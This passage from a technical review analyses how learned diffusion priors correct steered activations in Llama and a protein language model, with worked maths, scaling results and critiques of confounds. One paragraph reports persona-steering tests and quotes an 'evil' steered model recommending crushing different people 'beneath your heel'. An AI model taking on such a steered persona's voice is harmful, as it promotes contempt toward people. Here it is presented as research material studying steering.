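Each step takes a weighted average of the current vector and the network's estimate of the clean one. A step from t = 0.5 to t' = 0.475 gives the estimate a weight of 5%. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner vector, and the last step, to t' = 0, returns the estimate alone. With an ideal denoiser and enough steps, the procedure ends on the circle in the earlier example, while applying the denoiser once ends inside it. Permenter and Yuan show that DDIM, an image sampler with the same kind of averaging step, performs gradient descent on the squared distance to the data if the denoiser projects exactly onto the data.

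### Partial noising and denoising

Generating from pure noise produces a random plausible activation unrelated to the edit. Starting instead from a noisy copy of the edited activation at some intermediate t can keep part of the edit.

This idea comes from image editing. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) took a rough guide, such as a few coloured strokes, added enough noise to hide its unnatural details but not its overall layout, and ran an image denoiser on the result. This required no strokes paired with photographs, because the denoiser had learned only what photographs look like.

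They measured realism by comparing the distribution of the outputs with that of real images, and faithfulness by the squared distance between each output and its guide. More noise made the images more realistic and less faithful. Starting times between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable guides. A completely white guide needed more noise because even the closest realistic image was far from it. Meng and colleagues suggest searching for a good starting time on one image and then using it for all guides in the same task. (Their times follow a different noise schedule, so the same number doesn't mean the same amount of noise in flow matching.)

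Luo and colleagues apply the procedure to activations as follows:

1. Add the steering vector to get the edited activation h' = h + αv.
2. Standardise h' by subtracting the mean of natural activations and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the result x.
3. Add noise to get z_t = (1 − t)x + tε.
4. Take Euler steps from t down to 0.
5. Undo the standardisation and pass the result to the later layers.

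They use t = 0.5 and 20 steps at every steering strength. The steps add no further randomness, so the output is determined once ε is drawn. Meng and colleagues' sampler instead adds fresh noise at each step, which changes how much of an edit remains.

Adding noise to an edited activation before denoising it makes the noise level given to the denoiser more accurate. The edited activation is at some unknown distance D from the data. Random noise with standard deviation σ in each of n dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the edit, so adding it makes the distance about √(D² + nσ²). The denoiser's noise level corresponds to a distance of √n × σ, and for any D between 0 and √n × σ, the actual distance is between 1 and 1.41 times that. Without the added noise, a lightly edited activation would be much closer to the data than the noise level implies, and the denoiser would move it too far.

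The edit also has to come before the denoising. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of pushing a sample toward a goal while a sampler runs. A push after the denoiser can move the sample off the surface, but if the push comes first, the denoiser can remove the part that points away from the surface. The paper's convergence guarantees apply to a push repeated at every step, whereas a steering edit pushes only once, before the sampler starts.

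### A worked example with two directions

Standardisation sets the variance of each coordinate to 1, but if coordinates are correlated, activations can still vary much more or less along other directions. Suppose that standardised activations vary independently along two such directions, like Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, and that an edit moves an activation to 3 along each, or (3, 3). This is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in the wide direction, which is unremarkable, but 30 in the narrow one, which practically never happens naturally.

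Along a direction with standard deviation s, noisy natural activations have a standard deviation of √((1 − t)²s² + t²). For Gaussian data, the ideal velocity is proportional to z_t, so each small step just rescales it. By t = 0, these steps have rescaled the whole noisy distribution back to standard deviation s, and each value is still as many standard deviations from the mean as it was at the start. The output is therefore

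z_t × s/√((1 − t)²s² + t²)

Substituting z_t = (1 − t)x + tε and averaging over the noise shows that the sampler keeps this fraction of the displacement x:

k = s(1 − t)/√((1 − t)²s² + t²)

At t = 0.5, k is about 0.89 in the wide direction and 0.10 in the narrow one, so (3, 3) becomes (2.68, 0.30) on average. The one-step posterior mean instead multiplies each coordinate by k² on average. At this noise level, k² is s²/(s² + 1), or about 0.80 in the wide direction and 0.01 in the narrow one. A stochastic sampler like that of Meng and colleagues draws a random clean vector given z_t, so it also multiplies each coordinate by k² on average, but its output varies more.

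| Correction at t = 0.5 | Wide direction, average ± spread | Narrow direction, average ± spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Deterministic sampler | 2.68 ± 0.89 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |
| Stochastic sampler | 2.40 ± 1.20 | 0.03 ± 0.10 |
| One-step posterior mean | 2.40 ± 0.80 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |

Neither sampler is better in general. The deterministic sampler keeps somewhat more of the edit in the wide direction, but its output in the narrow direction is still, on average, three natural standard deviations from the mean. The stochastic sampler corrects the narrow direction almost completely.

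The noise level involves the same trade-off. At t = 0.2, the deterministic sampler returns (2.98, 1.11) on average, which is still 11 standard deviations from the mean in the narrow direction. At t = 0.8, it returns (1.34, 0.07). The narrow component is then typical, but more than half of the displacement in the wide direction is lost, and the random spread in that direction (1.79) is larger than the 1.34 that remains.

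Denoising therefore preserves an edit to the extent that natural activations vary in its direction, regardless of which displacement the experimenter intended. If the useful part of a steering vector lies in a direction where activations vary little, and its side effects lie in one where they vary a lot, denoising will remove the useful part and keep the side effects.

A DiffMean vector is the difference between the mean activations on two sets of real texts, so natural activations must vary along it, but they may vary very little if the concept is rare. Suppose one activation in 1,000 belongs to a cluster five units from the rest, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 along the line between them. The overall standard deviation along this line is only 0.19. A prior that treated the data as one Gaussian would keep just 18% of an edit that moved an activation into the rare cluster.

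The ideal denoiser for the two clusters would do much better, returning the edit to the rare cluster about nine times in ten with the deterministic sampler. This is a reason to train a denoiser on a very large sample instead of fitting a Gaussian, provided the sample contains enough examples of the rare state for the network to learn it.

### How the correction can fail

Tweedie's formula describes an ideal denoiser, but the network is trained only on noisy copies of natural activations. An edited activation can be far from all of those copies even after noise is added. In 4,096 dimensions, Gaussian noise with σ = 1 has a length of about 64, but its component along any one direction is typically around 1. A steering vector has its whole length in one direction. If that length is 64 after standardisation, mixing with noise at t = 0.5 leaves a displacement of 32. In a direction where s = 1,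 noisy natural activations have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the displacement is about 45 standard deviations.

The network has to extrapolate at such a point, and the theory doesn't determine its output. Meeting Permenter and Yuan's condition on distance doesn't prevent this, because a steering vector can have the same length as the training noise without resembling it.

With more noise, denoising removes more of an unnatural displacement, but also more of everything else in the activation. In a direction where s = 1, the deterministic sampler keeps 71% of a displacement at t = 0.5 and 24% at t = 0.8. It keeps the same fractions of any information about the prompt that the original activation carried in that direction. As t approaches 1, the posterior mean approaches the mean of all activations, while the samplers return a random activation that may be ordinary but is unrelated to the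 prompt or the edit.

Clusters that are close together compared with the noise cause a different problem. Suppose natural activations form two tight clusters at −1 and 1, and an edit moves an activation from −1 to 0.3. With σ = 1, the posterior mean for an input of 0.3 is 0.29, which is between the clusters, where there are no natural activations. The deterministic sampler ends in one of the clusters, but which one depends on the random noise. At t = 0.5, the sampler undoes the edit 38% of the time by returning the activation to its original cluster.

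Permenter and Yuan acknowledge that their error bound can fail for an input midway between two data points. They found no sign of this failure in 10,000 sampling runs on a dataset of small images. Steering is more likely to cause it, because a moderate edit often moves an activation part of the way from one group toward another.

Taking too few steps also makes the output more like an average. A single Euler step from t to 0 returns the posterior mean. In the two-direction example, one step keeps 0.80 and 0.01 of the displacement along the two directions, and two steps keep 0.84 and 0.03. Twenty steps keep 0.89 and 0.09, close to the limit of 0.89 and 0.10. Starting from pure noise, a single step with an ideal denoiser would return the same mean activation every time.

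Luo and colleagues observed a milder form of this when they generated activations from noise. With few steps, the results covered only part of the range of real activations. With around 20 steps, they were hard to tell apart from real ones in a plot of the two directions in which activations vary most. The plot is a coarse check because it shows only two of 4,096 dimensions and leaves out the directions in which activations vary little, where a correction has the most to remove.

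## An unconditional prior: the Generative Latent Prior

Luo and colleagues trained the Generative Latent Prior (GLP) on a billion activations and used it to correct steered activations. The GLP is unconditional, so its only inputs are a noisy activation and the noise level t. The preprint appeared in February 2026, and ICML later accepted the paper.

### Training data, network and cost

Luo and colleagues trained separate priors for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The training text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages also used to train language models. They cut each document at 2,048 tokens, ran it through the model, and recorded the activation of every token except the marker that begins the document. They recorded activations at layer 7 of the 1B model, which has 16 layers, and at layer 15 of the 8B model.

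A large sample helps the prior learn rare states, because a state that occurs once in a million tokens still appears about a thousand times in a billion. At two bytes per number, a billion Llama 8B activations would take about 8 terabytes, so Luo and colleagues never stored them all at once. One process ran Llama and filled a fixed-size buffer with activations, while another trained the prior on them and then emptied the buffer.

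The denoiser is a stack of feedforward blocks like those between Llama's attention layers. Each block computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through a smooth gate, and multiplies the two results element by element. It then maps the product back to the original width and adds it to the running vector. The noise level scales the input to each gate. The running vector is twice as wide as an activation, and the gated layer inside each block is twice as wide as the running vector. Early experiments showed that the network had to be wide relative to its input to generate good activations.

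The blocks contain no attention, so the prior processes each token's activation separately, as SAEs do. Llama's lower layers have already added information about the earlier text to each activation, but the prior can't compare an activation with the ones around it. It therefore assigns an activation typical of cooking text the same probability in a proof as in a recipe.

Training used each activation once, in batches of 4,096, on a single A100 GPU, and the longest run took 5.6 days. Applying the prior takes much more computation than adding a steering vector, which takes almost none. The Llama 8B prior has 3.4 billion parameters, and a correction runs it 20 times for every token, which takes roughly 8.5 times as much arithmetic as running Llama 8B once.

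Luo and colleagues also trained a single prior on all 16 layers of Llama 1B by giving it the layer's position as an extra input. On the middle layer, its samples had a Fréchet distance of 0.66 from real activations, compared with 0.55 for a prior trained on that layer alone.

### How closely its samples resemble real activations

To check the priors, Luo and colleagues generated 50,000 activations from pure noise, using 1,000 denoising steps, and measured their Fréchet distance from real ones. According to *Llama Frechet Distance Reference Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each real activation came from a random position in a different document. For comparison, they scored existing SAEs' reconstructions of real activations in the same way. The distance between two sets of real activations serves as the floor.

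| Model | Source of the activations | Parameters | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Floor | – | 0.22 |
| | SAE reconstructions | 0.1 billion | 1.99 |
| | GLP, 3 blocks | 0.5 billion | 0.68 |
| | GLP, 6 blocks | 0.9 billion | 0.61 |
| | GLP, 12 blocks | 1.7 billion | 0.55 |
| | GLP, 24 blocks | 3.3 billion | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B | Floor | – | 2.60 |
| | SAE reconstructions | 1.0 billion | 6.91 |
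| | GLP, 6 blocks | 3.4 billion | 5.93 |

The prior's advantage over the SAE is large for Llama 1B but modest for Llama 8B, where its distance is 14% lower than the SAE's. Most of the steering tests use the Llama 8B prior.

The SAE and the prior each have advantages in this comparison. The SAE starts from real activations, while the prior starts from noise, which is harder. But the priors have more parameters, over 30 times as many for the largest Llama 1B prior. They also only have to match the distribution as a whole, whereas an SAE is trained to approximate each activation with a few features. Whatever the SAE leaves out reduces the variance of its reconstructions, and the Fréchet distance penalises this reduction.

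Distances for different language models aren't directly comparable either. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) divides each prior's distance by the floor for the same language model. On that measure, the largest Llama 1B prior scores 2.4 and the Llama 8B prior 2.3, so they look about equally good. But the floor comes from having a finite sample and would shrink with a larger one, so the ratio depends on the sample size as well as the prior.

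Luo and colleagues plotted activations along the two directions of greatest variation and found the SAE's reconstructions as hard to tell apart from real activations as the prior's samples. But both had Fréchet distances more than twice the floor.

In the second check, which is closer to what a correction has to do, Luo and colleagues applied their steering correction to unedited activations and put the results back into the model. This raised Llama 8B's average next-token loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity rises by about 5% and 22%, respectively.

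Luo and colleagues were surprised that the prior did better, because they hadn't trained it to reconstruct activations. They suggest that an SAE sacrifices accuracy for sparsity and so produces less plausible vectors, while the prior's output is slightly altered but still plausible. But the two methods also work from different amounts of information, since the SAE has to describe an activation with a small number of features, while the prior receives all 4,096 coordinates with noise added to each. In standardised coordinates at t = 0.5, the signal and the noise have equal variance, so the noisy copy can carry up to half a bit per coordinate, or 2,048 bits in total. At a lower t it could carry more, and at t = 0 the correction would return the original activation and add no loss. The result therefore depends on the noise level as well as on how well the prior has learned the distribution.

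Luo and colleagues ran the same test on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 8B, which was trained further to answer requests, without retraining the prior. The added loss rose from 0.051 to 0.086 for the prior and from 0.198 to 0.222 for the SAE. They call both declines in quality minor, though the prior's added loss grew by about two thirds. Both tests used ordinary web text, so these figures reflect the change in the model's weights but not a switch from web pages to conversations.

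### The scaling law

Luo and colleagues trained priors of four sizes on Llama 1B activations and tracked the denoising loss as training went on. They estimated the compute C, in arithmetic operations, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training activations. The lowest loss reached with a given amount of compute closely followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

The constant 0.52 is an estimate of the loss that even an ideal network would have, since it can't recover the exact noise from a noisy vector.

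For comparison, a network that always predicted zero would have a loss of 2 per coordinate, because the target is the noise minus the clean activation and each has variance 1 in standardised coordinates. A network that used only the mean of 0 and variance of 1 for each coordinate, ignoring correlations between coordinates, would have a best possible loss of π/2, or about 1.57. The formula gives a loss of 0.76 for the largest Llama 1B prior, which took about 2 × 10^19 operations to train.

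Part of this improvement probably comes from correlations between coordinates, which a single Gaussian with the right covariance would also capture. The lowest possible loss for data from such a Gaussian is π/2 times its average standard deviation along its principal directions. Luo and colleagues don't report this value, which would help show how much the deep network learned beyond the covariance.

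According to the law, the part of the loss above 0.52 halves each time compute rises by a factor of 60. One such increase would lower the largest prior's loss from 0.76 to 0.64. At the same training speed, it would also lengthen a 5.6-day run on a single GPU to about 11 months. The loss estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, since no prior had more than 3.4 billion parameters or used more than a billion activations.

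The loss is useful mainly because steering quality improves as it falls. Luo and colleagues used checkpoints of the Llama 1B priors from different stages of training to correct activations steered toward positive sentiment. The average of the concept and fluency scores rose roughly linearly as the loss fell, and each score also improved on its own. If this relationship continued to hold, steering quality would approach a ceiling as the loss approached 0.52, and halving the remaining gap between the loss and 0.52 would take 60 times more compute each time.

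The evidence for this relationship comes from one task and one small language model. Luo and colleagues trained only one prior for Llama 8B, so they couldn't test whether steering also improves there as the loss falls. The loss and the steering score both improve as training goes on, so the correlation doesn't prove that lowering the loss another way, such as by changing the training data, would improve steering.

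The prior can also be used to read activations. On 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for Llama 8B, the best single unit inside the prior had an average AUC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.82 for the best of Llama's own neurons and 0.76 for the best SAE feature.

### Three steering tests

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on three kinds of steering vector, with t = 0.5 and 20 steps in every case.

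| | SAE features | Personas | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | Llama 1B |
| Steering vectors | 500 random SAE decoder directions | 3 persona vectors | 1 DiffMean vector |
| Prompts | 5 instructions per feature | 20 questions per persona, 10 answers each | 100 neutral sentence openings |
| Outputs per strength | 2,500 | 200 per persona | 100 |
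| Longest output | 128 tokens | 128 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Strengths | r from 0.2 to 2.0 | α from 0.2 to 5.0 | r from 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Judge's scale | 0 to 2 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 2 |

An SAE feature's description is based on what the encoder detects, but steering uses the decoder's direction. If steering doesn't produce the described concept, the encoder and decoder may not match, or the decoder direction may push activations somewhere implausible. In the SAE test, the correction gave a better concept-fluency curve. Since the correction can't repair a mismatch between encoder and decoder, Luo and colleagues conclude that implausible activations cause some of the failures.

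The examples show how limited the success was. One feature represents increases and changes in statistics. At r = 0.8, without correction, Llama answered a question about a trip to Okinawa by describing a suspension bridge. With correction at r = 0.87, it wrote about temperatures of "10-15 degrees" and "20-25 degrees", which fits the feature better. Neither text would help a traveller much. The average fluency scores at these strengths were only 0.56 and 0.65 out of 2. The test also omitted the *AxBench* instruct score, which measures whether a response answers the request. The prior isn't conditioned on the prompt, so a correction could plausibly make responses answer the request less well, and the test wouldn't detect it.

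The persona test used vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour. The prior was trained on activations from web pages run through the base model, so this test applied it to a different model and a different kind of text. The correction still gave higher concept scores at the same fluency for all three personas.

Luo and colleagues published several pairs of answers from the evil persona, at strengths chosen to equalize average fluency. When asked how to treat people who are different, the corrected model recommended crushing them "beneath your heel", while the uncorrected one mostly talked about dividing and conquering. The corrected answers express the persona more strongly, but they aren't good prose, as the matched fluency score was 34 out of 100.

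The scaling results for Llama 1B came from the sentiment test, which Luo and colleagues then repeated on Llama 8B with 1,000 openings and two different measures. They used a sentiment classifier instead of the judge for the concept score, and measured fluency by the negative log-likelihood of the text under Llama 8B itself. The correction improved the curve for both positive and negative sentiment. At r = 1.2 without correction, the model repeated that it "was a very good student". At r = 1.6 with correction, it continued the same opening by describing a childhood fascination with the story of a girl born with a disability. The average negative log-likelihood was 2.6 in both settings. Repetitive text scores well on this measure, so the comparison may understate the benefit of the correction.

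The correction helped most at r = 1 or above, so Luo and colleagues averaged the scaling results only over this range. For SAE features, the uncorrected text had lost most of its fluency by r = 0.8. Some of the largest gains may therefore come at strengths that nobody would choose in practice, unless the correction makes them usable.

### Whether the activation returned to the manifold

Luo and colleagues attribute the better curves to the prior, which they say projects edited activations back onto the manifold while preserving their meaning. The curves show only that the corrected model writes better text for a given amount of the concept. None of the quality checks covers the projection of edited activations, because the Fréchet distance was computed on activations generated from noise and the reconstruction test used unedited ones.

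Returning an activation to the manifold has to mean that the corrected activation is more probable, or that the later layers process it more normally. It can't mean that a prompt could now produce the activation, because corrected activations are very probably as unreachable as the steered ones that Mishra and colleagues studied. The correction also makes several other changes that could improve the text even if the activation is neither more probable nor processed more normally.

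One of them is that the correction weakens the edit. In all three published pairs of settings with similar fluency, the corrected model used the higher strength (r = 1.6 instead of 1.2, α = 3.0 instead of 2.0, and r = 0.87 instead of 0.8). If the correction only weakened the edit, it would have kept about 75%, 67% and 92% of the edit, respectively. These figures are plausible because, in the previous section's Gaussian example, denoising at t = 0.5 keeps 71% of a displacement in a direction with standard deviation 1.

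Uniform weakening can't explain a better curve, though. If the correction always kept 75% of the edit, the results at r = 1.6 would match the uncorrected results at r = 1.2, and every corrected point would lie on the uncorrected curve. The scaling results don't rule out uniform weakening, because they average over strengths of 1 and above. At these strengths, the uncorrected edit may be so strong that the concept score is falling too, as Louapre found with the Eiffel Tower feature. Weakening alone could then raise both scores.

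A correction could produce a better curve by weakening edits unevenly. Louapre also found that the best steering strength varies from prompt to prompt. If the correction removes more of an edit where the edit is too strong and less where it is too weak, the average scores will improve even if the correction changes only the steering coordinate.

To test whether the correction helps only by weakening the edit, one could measure the steering coordinate of every corrected activation and build two hybrids. The first would combine the corrected coordinate with the original activation's components in all other directions, which is the same as a hard clamp at the corrected value. The second would combine the uncorrected coordinate with the prior's values in all other directions. If the first hybrid gave text as good as the full correction, weakening would be enough to explain the gain. If only the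 second kept most of the gain, the improvement would have to come from the other directions, as the manifold explanation predicts. Eshraghi and colleagues already use a related clamp, which keeps the steering coordinate within a range so that the edit doesn't exceed the feature's natural strength.

The correction may also change the length of the activation. An activation steered at r = 1.6 is nearly twice its original length if the steering vector is perpendicular to it, while the prior has learned to return vectors of ordinary length. Most transformers rescale each layer's input, so the later layers still compute updates of about the usual size, but these updates are only about half as large as usual relative to the lengthened activation. Restoring the length could therefore help even if the direction stayed abnormal. An experimenter could test this by rescaling each edited activation to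 the length of its corrected version, without denoising it, and comparing the resulting text. Hinjos and Urcelay hold the length fixed when they steer proteins toward a biochemical property, so that the steering strength affects only the direction.

A third possibility is that the correction helps by adding randomness. Strong steering adds the same large vector at every token, and repetition is one of its most visible effects. The correction mixes new noise into every activation, which could break a loop in the same way as choosing tokens more randomly. In the Gaussian example with standard deviation 1, half the variance of the corrected values at t = 0.5 comes from this noise. On unedited activations, noising and denoising together raised Llama's loss by only 0.051, so the remaining noise usually has little effect on the model's predictions, though a small disturbance may be enough to end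 a repetition.

Using the same noise vector for every token would remove this variation but leave the rest of the correction in place. An experimenter could also add noise with the same covariance as the variation in the prior's output, without denoising. If the first change removed the improvement, or the second reproduced it, much of the improvement would be due to randomness.

The correction could change the concept score even without steering, by moving every activation toward those typical of ordinary web text. Hinjos and Urcelay found such a shift in proteins and subtracted the score at α = 0 from their results. The steering strengths Luo and colleagues list start at 0.2 or 1.0, so they don't include α = 0.

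The scaling results are the best evidence against some of these alternatives. All the Llama 1B priors received the same steering vectors and the same amount of noise, but those with a lower loss produced better steering, so added noise alone can't explain the difference. Restoring the length probably can't either, unless the weaker priors failed to learn even the typical length of an activation. The results don't rule out uneven weakening, because a better prior might still be better at adjusting the strength of the edit. The gains are largest for strong edits, but this doesn't help separate the explanations, because strong edits also do the most to lengthen activations and cause repetition.

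A direct test would measure how plausible the activations are before and after correction. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high denoising loss could flag unusual activations, but using the loss of the same prior that made the correction would be partly circular. A prior trained separately on other text, or the local PCA distance that Grant and colleagues use, would be a fairer measure. Combined with the hybrids, such a measurement could show whether the activations that become more plausible also give better text.

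### Limitations that Luo and colleagues acknowledge

One of the three limitations Luo and colleagues name is that the prior models each token's activation independently. It therefore can't learn how activations at neighbouring positions relate to each other, and correcting each one separately may produce a sequence of activations that no real text would. They suggest modelling several tokens at once.

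The prior is also unconditional. During steering, it gets information about the prompt only from a noisy copy of the edited activation, and the noise that hides the damage from the edit also hides some of the information in the original activation. One suggestion is to give the prior the clean activation as well, which requires no extra computation because the language model already computes it just before the edit.

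Their third limitation is that they focus on the residual stream at a single layer. The prior for all 16 layers of Llama 1B is a first step beyond this, but they compared it with the single-layer priors only on the middle layer. It is therefore unclear how well the correction works for edits near the beginning or end of the network, or to other vectors, such as the outputs of individual attention heads.

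## Whether a corrected activation stays plausible as generation continues

A correction produces one activation, but a language model computes a new one for every token, and each depends on those before it. The claim that a correction keeps a model in plausible states could therefore mean three things. *Single-vector typicality* means each corrected activation looks ordinary by itself. *Joint plausibility* means the activations of all the tokens fit together as they would for a real text. *Natural output* means the unedited model produces ordinary activations when it processes the finished text from the beginning.

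The prior that Luo and colleagues trained learns the distribution of activations for one token at one layer, so it measures only how typical a single vector is. But two activations can each be common and almost never occur together. Suppose one coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at each of two neighbouring tokens, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The values 1 and −1 are each unremarkable, but their difference is 4.5 times its standard deviation. A prior that treats tokens separately can't distinguish this pair from the ordinary pair 1 and 1.

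A correction can itself create such mismatches. In this example, an ideal deterministic sampler at t = 0.5 turns each value x into 0.71x + 0.71ε, with new noise ε for each token. The new values still have a standard deviation of 1, so each is as typical as before, but the correlation between the tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Using the same noise for both tokens would raise the correlation to 0.95, which is too high.

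Whether the output is natural depends on the tokens the model chooses. When the model processes its own text as a prompt, every activation it computes is reachable, because that prompt produces it. These activations can still be very improbable if the text is gibberish.

### Steering a protein language model

Hinjos and Urcelay tested both the single activation and the finished output on a *protein language model*, which learns from the amino-acid sequences of proteins much as a text model learns from sentences. There are 20 standard amino acids, and each position in a protein is called a residue. Their model, ESM-2-8M, has 8 million parameters and learned to predict hidden residues from those on both sides. The prior has ten times as many parameters and learned from 500 million activations at layer 4.

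Generation starts from a natural protein and rewrites it over 30 rounds:

1. Replace a random 10% of the residues with a mask token.
2. Run the model up to layer 4, add the steering vector at the masked positions, and restore each activation's original length.
3. In the corrected arm only, add noise up to t = 0.7 and denoise in 20 steps.
4. Run the remaining layers and sample a new amino acid at each masked position.

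The next round starts from the new sequence and recomputes every activation. By the end, the loop has resampled residues three times on average and left only about 4% of them unsampled.

Hinjos and Urcelay steered average hydrophobicity (how strongly the residues avoid water), electric charge per residue, and an instability index based on pairs of neighbouring residues. All three can be calculated directly from the sequence. For each property, they steered 40 low-scoring proteins upward and 40 high-scoring ones downward, at seven strengths, with and without correction. This gave 1,120 sequences per property.

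The steering effect is the change in the property from steering upward minus the change from steering downward. The table gives this effect in standard deviations of the property among natural proteins, and steering strength as a share of the average activation's length.

| Property | Strength 0.13, uncorrected | Strength 0.13, corrected | Strength 0.64, uncorrected | Strength 0.64, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
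| Hydrophobicity | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Charge | 0.0 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Instability | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The correction made steering effects larger and clearer. Without it, the effects became statistically distinguishable from zero only at strengths 4 to 12 times higher, depending on the property. Both arms restore the activation's length, so the correction must have helped in some other way. But a large effect does not show that the activations stayed plausible. A gap of 7.4 standard deviations means at least one of the two groups moved very far from where it would have ended without steering.

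### Typical after one correction, but not after thirty rounds

Hinjos and Urcelay tested the correction alone, without generating anything. They steered activations from real proteins toward hydrophobicity and measured the prior's denoising loss. The loss was 0.869 for unedited activations and 1.743 under the strongest edit, which a single correction reduced to 0.944. The correction removed more than 90% of the increase at every edit strength.

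They then ran the finished sequences through the unedited model and scored the new activations. Activations in the corrected arm were no more typical than those in the uncorrected arm. They don't give loss values for this comparison, so it isn't clear how unusual either set was.

Their explanation is that decoding discards the corrected activation. The model samples an amino acid, then computes a new activation from the sequence in the next round. A choice among 20 amino acids can carry at most 4.3 bits, while the corrected activation is a list of 320 numbers. The correction can therefore affect later activations only by changing which amino acids the model chooses.

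A mismatch between the two tests may also contribute. The loss measurements used activations from real proteins, but during generation the correction acts on masked positions. The prior was apparently trained on intact sequences, in which case its training data included no mask-token activations. The correction may then be less accurate during generation than the loss of 0.944 suggests. Training another prior on activations from masked positions would show how much this matters.

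### Drift with no edit at all

Hinjos and Urcelay set the steering strength to zero in some runs to measure what the procedure does without steering. In these runs, the loop still masks and resamples residues, and the corrected arm still adds and removes noise.

| Change in hydrophobicity at zero strength | From low-scoring proteins | From high-scoring proteins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +0.35 | −0.28 | +0.03 |
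| Corrected | +1.15 | +0.54 | +0.84 |

Without correction, both groups moved toward the middle, as expected when resampling replaces unusual residues with more common ones, but both became more hydrophobic with correction. The two averages differ by about 1.8 standard deviations, so correction alone shifts hydrophobicity nearly as much as steering at a strength of 0.13. An experimenter who only steered upward could easily mistake this drift for successful steering.

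Comparing upward and downward steering removes the drift but not the pull toward the middle. Let b be the drift, m the pull toward the middle, and e the steering effect. Low-scoring proteins steered upward change by b + m + e, while high-scoring proteins steered downward change by b − m − e. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2m + 2e, which still includes m. Removing m requires measuring each change from the matching run at zero strength. Hinjos and Urcelay seem to have done this, since their uncorrected effects are close to zero at low strengths.

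The drift cancels completely only if it is the same in both directions and doesn't change with steering strength. The corrected runs aren't enough to confirm this, because they contain both the drift and the pull toward the middle, and a strong edit could change how the prior treats an activation.

A property can also stay constant while the protein's composition changes. In the corrected runs at zero strength, leucine's share rose by about 6 percentage points and valine's by 4 to 6, while all four main charged amino acids became rarer. The average charge hardly drifted because the losses of positively and negatively charged amino acids were about equal.

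Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the drift to the prior moving activations toward high-density regions. This explanation is probably incomplete. An ideal deterministic sampler can change individual proteins, but it preserves the distribution of natural activations, so it shouldn't make a balanced group of proteins more hydrophobic on average. A consistent shift suggests that the prior is inaccurate or that its inputs differ from its training data, as activations at masked positions probably do. Thirty rounds could then turn a small bias into a large one.

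### Structural motifs

Hydrophobicity and charge depend only on which amino acids a protein contains, so Hinjos and Urcelay also tried to produce structures that depend on how the amino acids are arranged. Starting from random sequences of 25 to 40 residues, they clamped one SAE feature to a chosen value and resampled every residue in each of 100 independent rounds. They kept the output of the round in which the feature was strongest.

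| Motif and measure | No clamp, uncorrected | No clamp, corrected | Strongest clamp, uncorrected | Strongest clamp, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, share of residues | 54% | 77% | 72% | 75% |
| Beta strand, share of residues | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11% | 6% |
| Coiled coil, share of sequences detected | 0% | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Zinc finger, share of sequences with a partial match | 65% | 67% | 91% | 93% |

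Hinjos and Urcelay count helix as the one consistent success, but most of the gain appears to be drift. The correction raised the share of helix from 54% to 77% without any steering. Adding the clamp never took it above 80%, and the strongest clamp brought it slightly below 77%. Without the correction, the clamp raised the share from 54% to as much as 76%.

The apparent gain for coiled coils is also misleading, because the detection program was counting long single helices, and a coiled coil consists of helices wound around each other. None of the sequences contained a complete zinc finger, even though the chosen feature was very good at detecting real ones.

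These failures are expected from an intervention that treats each position separately. A helix depends mostly on nearby residues, while a beta sheet or zinc finger needs particular residues that are far apart in the sequence to come together. Neither the clamp nor the prior can coordinate the choice of residues across distant positions, though the model's attention layers could in principle.

### Why the proteins stopped folding well

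Hinjos and Urcelay checked whether the sequences could still form proteins by using ESMFold, a structure predictor that gives a confidence score from 0 to 1 for the overall fold. Their six groups of natural starting proteins had average scores between 0.37 and 0.65. After 30 rounds with no steering or correction, all six averages had fallen to between 0.23 and 0.32. Neither full-strength steering nor the correction changed these scores much.

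The share of residues resampled explained the loss much better. Scores stayed close to natural until the loop had resampled about 15% of the residues, then declined. For the same total resampled, the number of rounds made no difference.

They also tried beam search, which makes a fixed number of single-residue substitutions and favours those that keep the sequence probable. With 50 substitutions and no steering, the fold score was 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the usual loop. But steering shifted hydrophobicity by at most about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with almost 9 for the loop.

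This is good evidence that rewriting alone is enough to ruin the fold, but weaker evidence that the correction does no structural harm, because the scores were already so low that further damage would be hard to detect. The motif experiments suggest that the correction can affect the fold. It raised the fold score of random sequences from 0.15 to 0.25 without a clamp, but lowered it from 0.24 to 0.13 with the strongest zinc-finger clamp.

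### Scoring typicality with the same prior

The improvement in loss from 1.743 to 0.944 is partly circular, because the same prior produced the corrected activations and scored them. If a prior assigns too much probability to some region of activation space, correction will move activations into that region, and their loss under that prior will be low.

A broken prior that has learned only one activation, h*, would return h* for any input. To score h*, one mixes it with noise ε to get z_t = (1 − t)h* + tε. The prior's estimate of the clean activation is always h*, so it predicts a velocity of (z_t − h*)/t. This equals ε − h*, the correct velocity, so h* gets a loss of 0 even though the correction has erased both the prompt and the edit.

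The prior that Hinjos and Urcelay trained doesn't have this flaw, since it also gives real activations a fairly low loss. Circularity doesn't affect the rise from 0.869 to 1.743 either, because the prior didn't produce the steered activations. Only the recovery to 0.944 needs an independent check. The negative result from rereading the sequences is more convincing, because any bias should have favoured the corrected condition, which still did no better.

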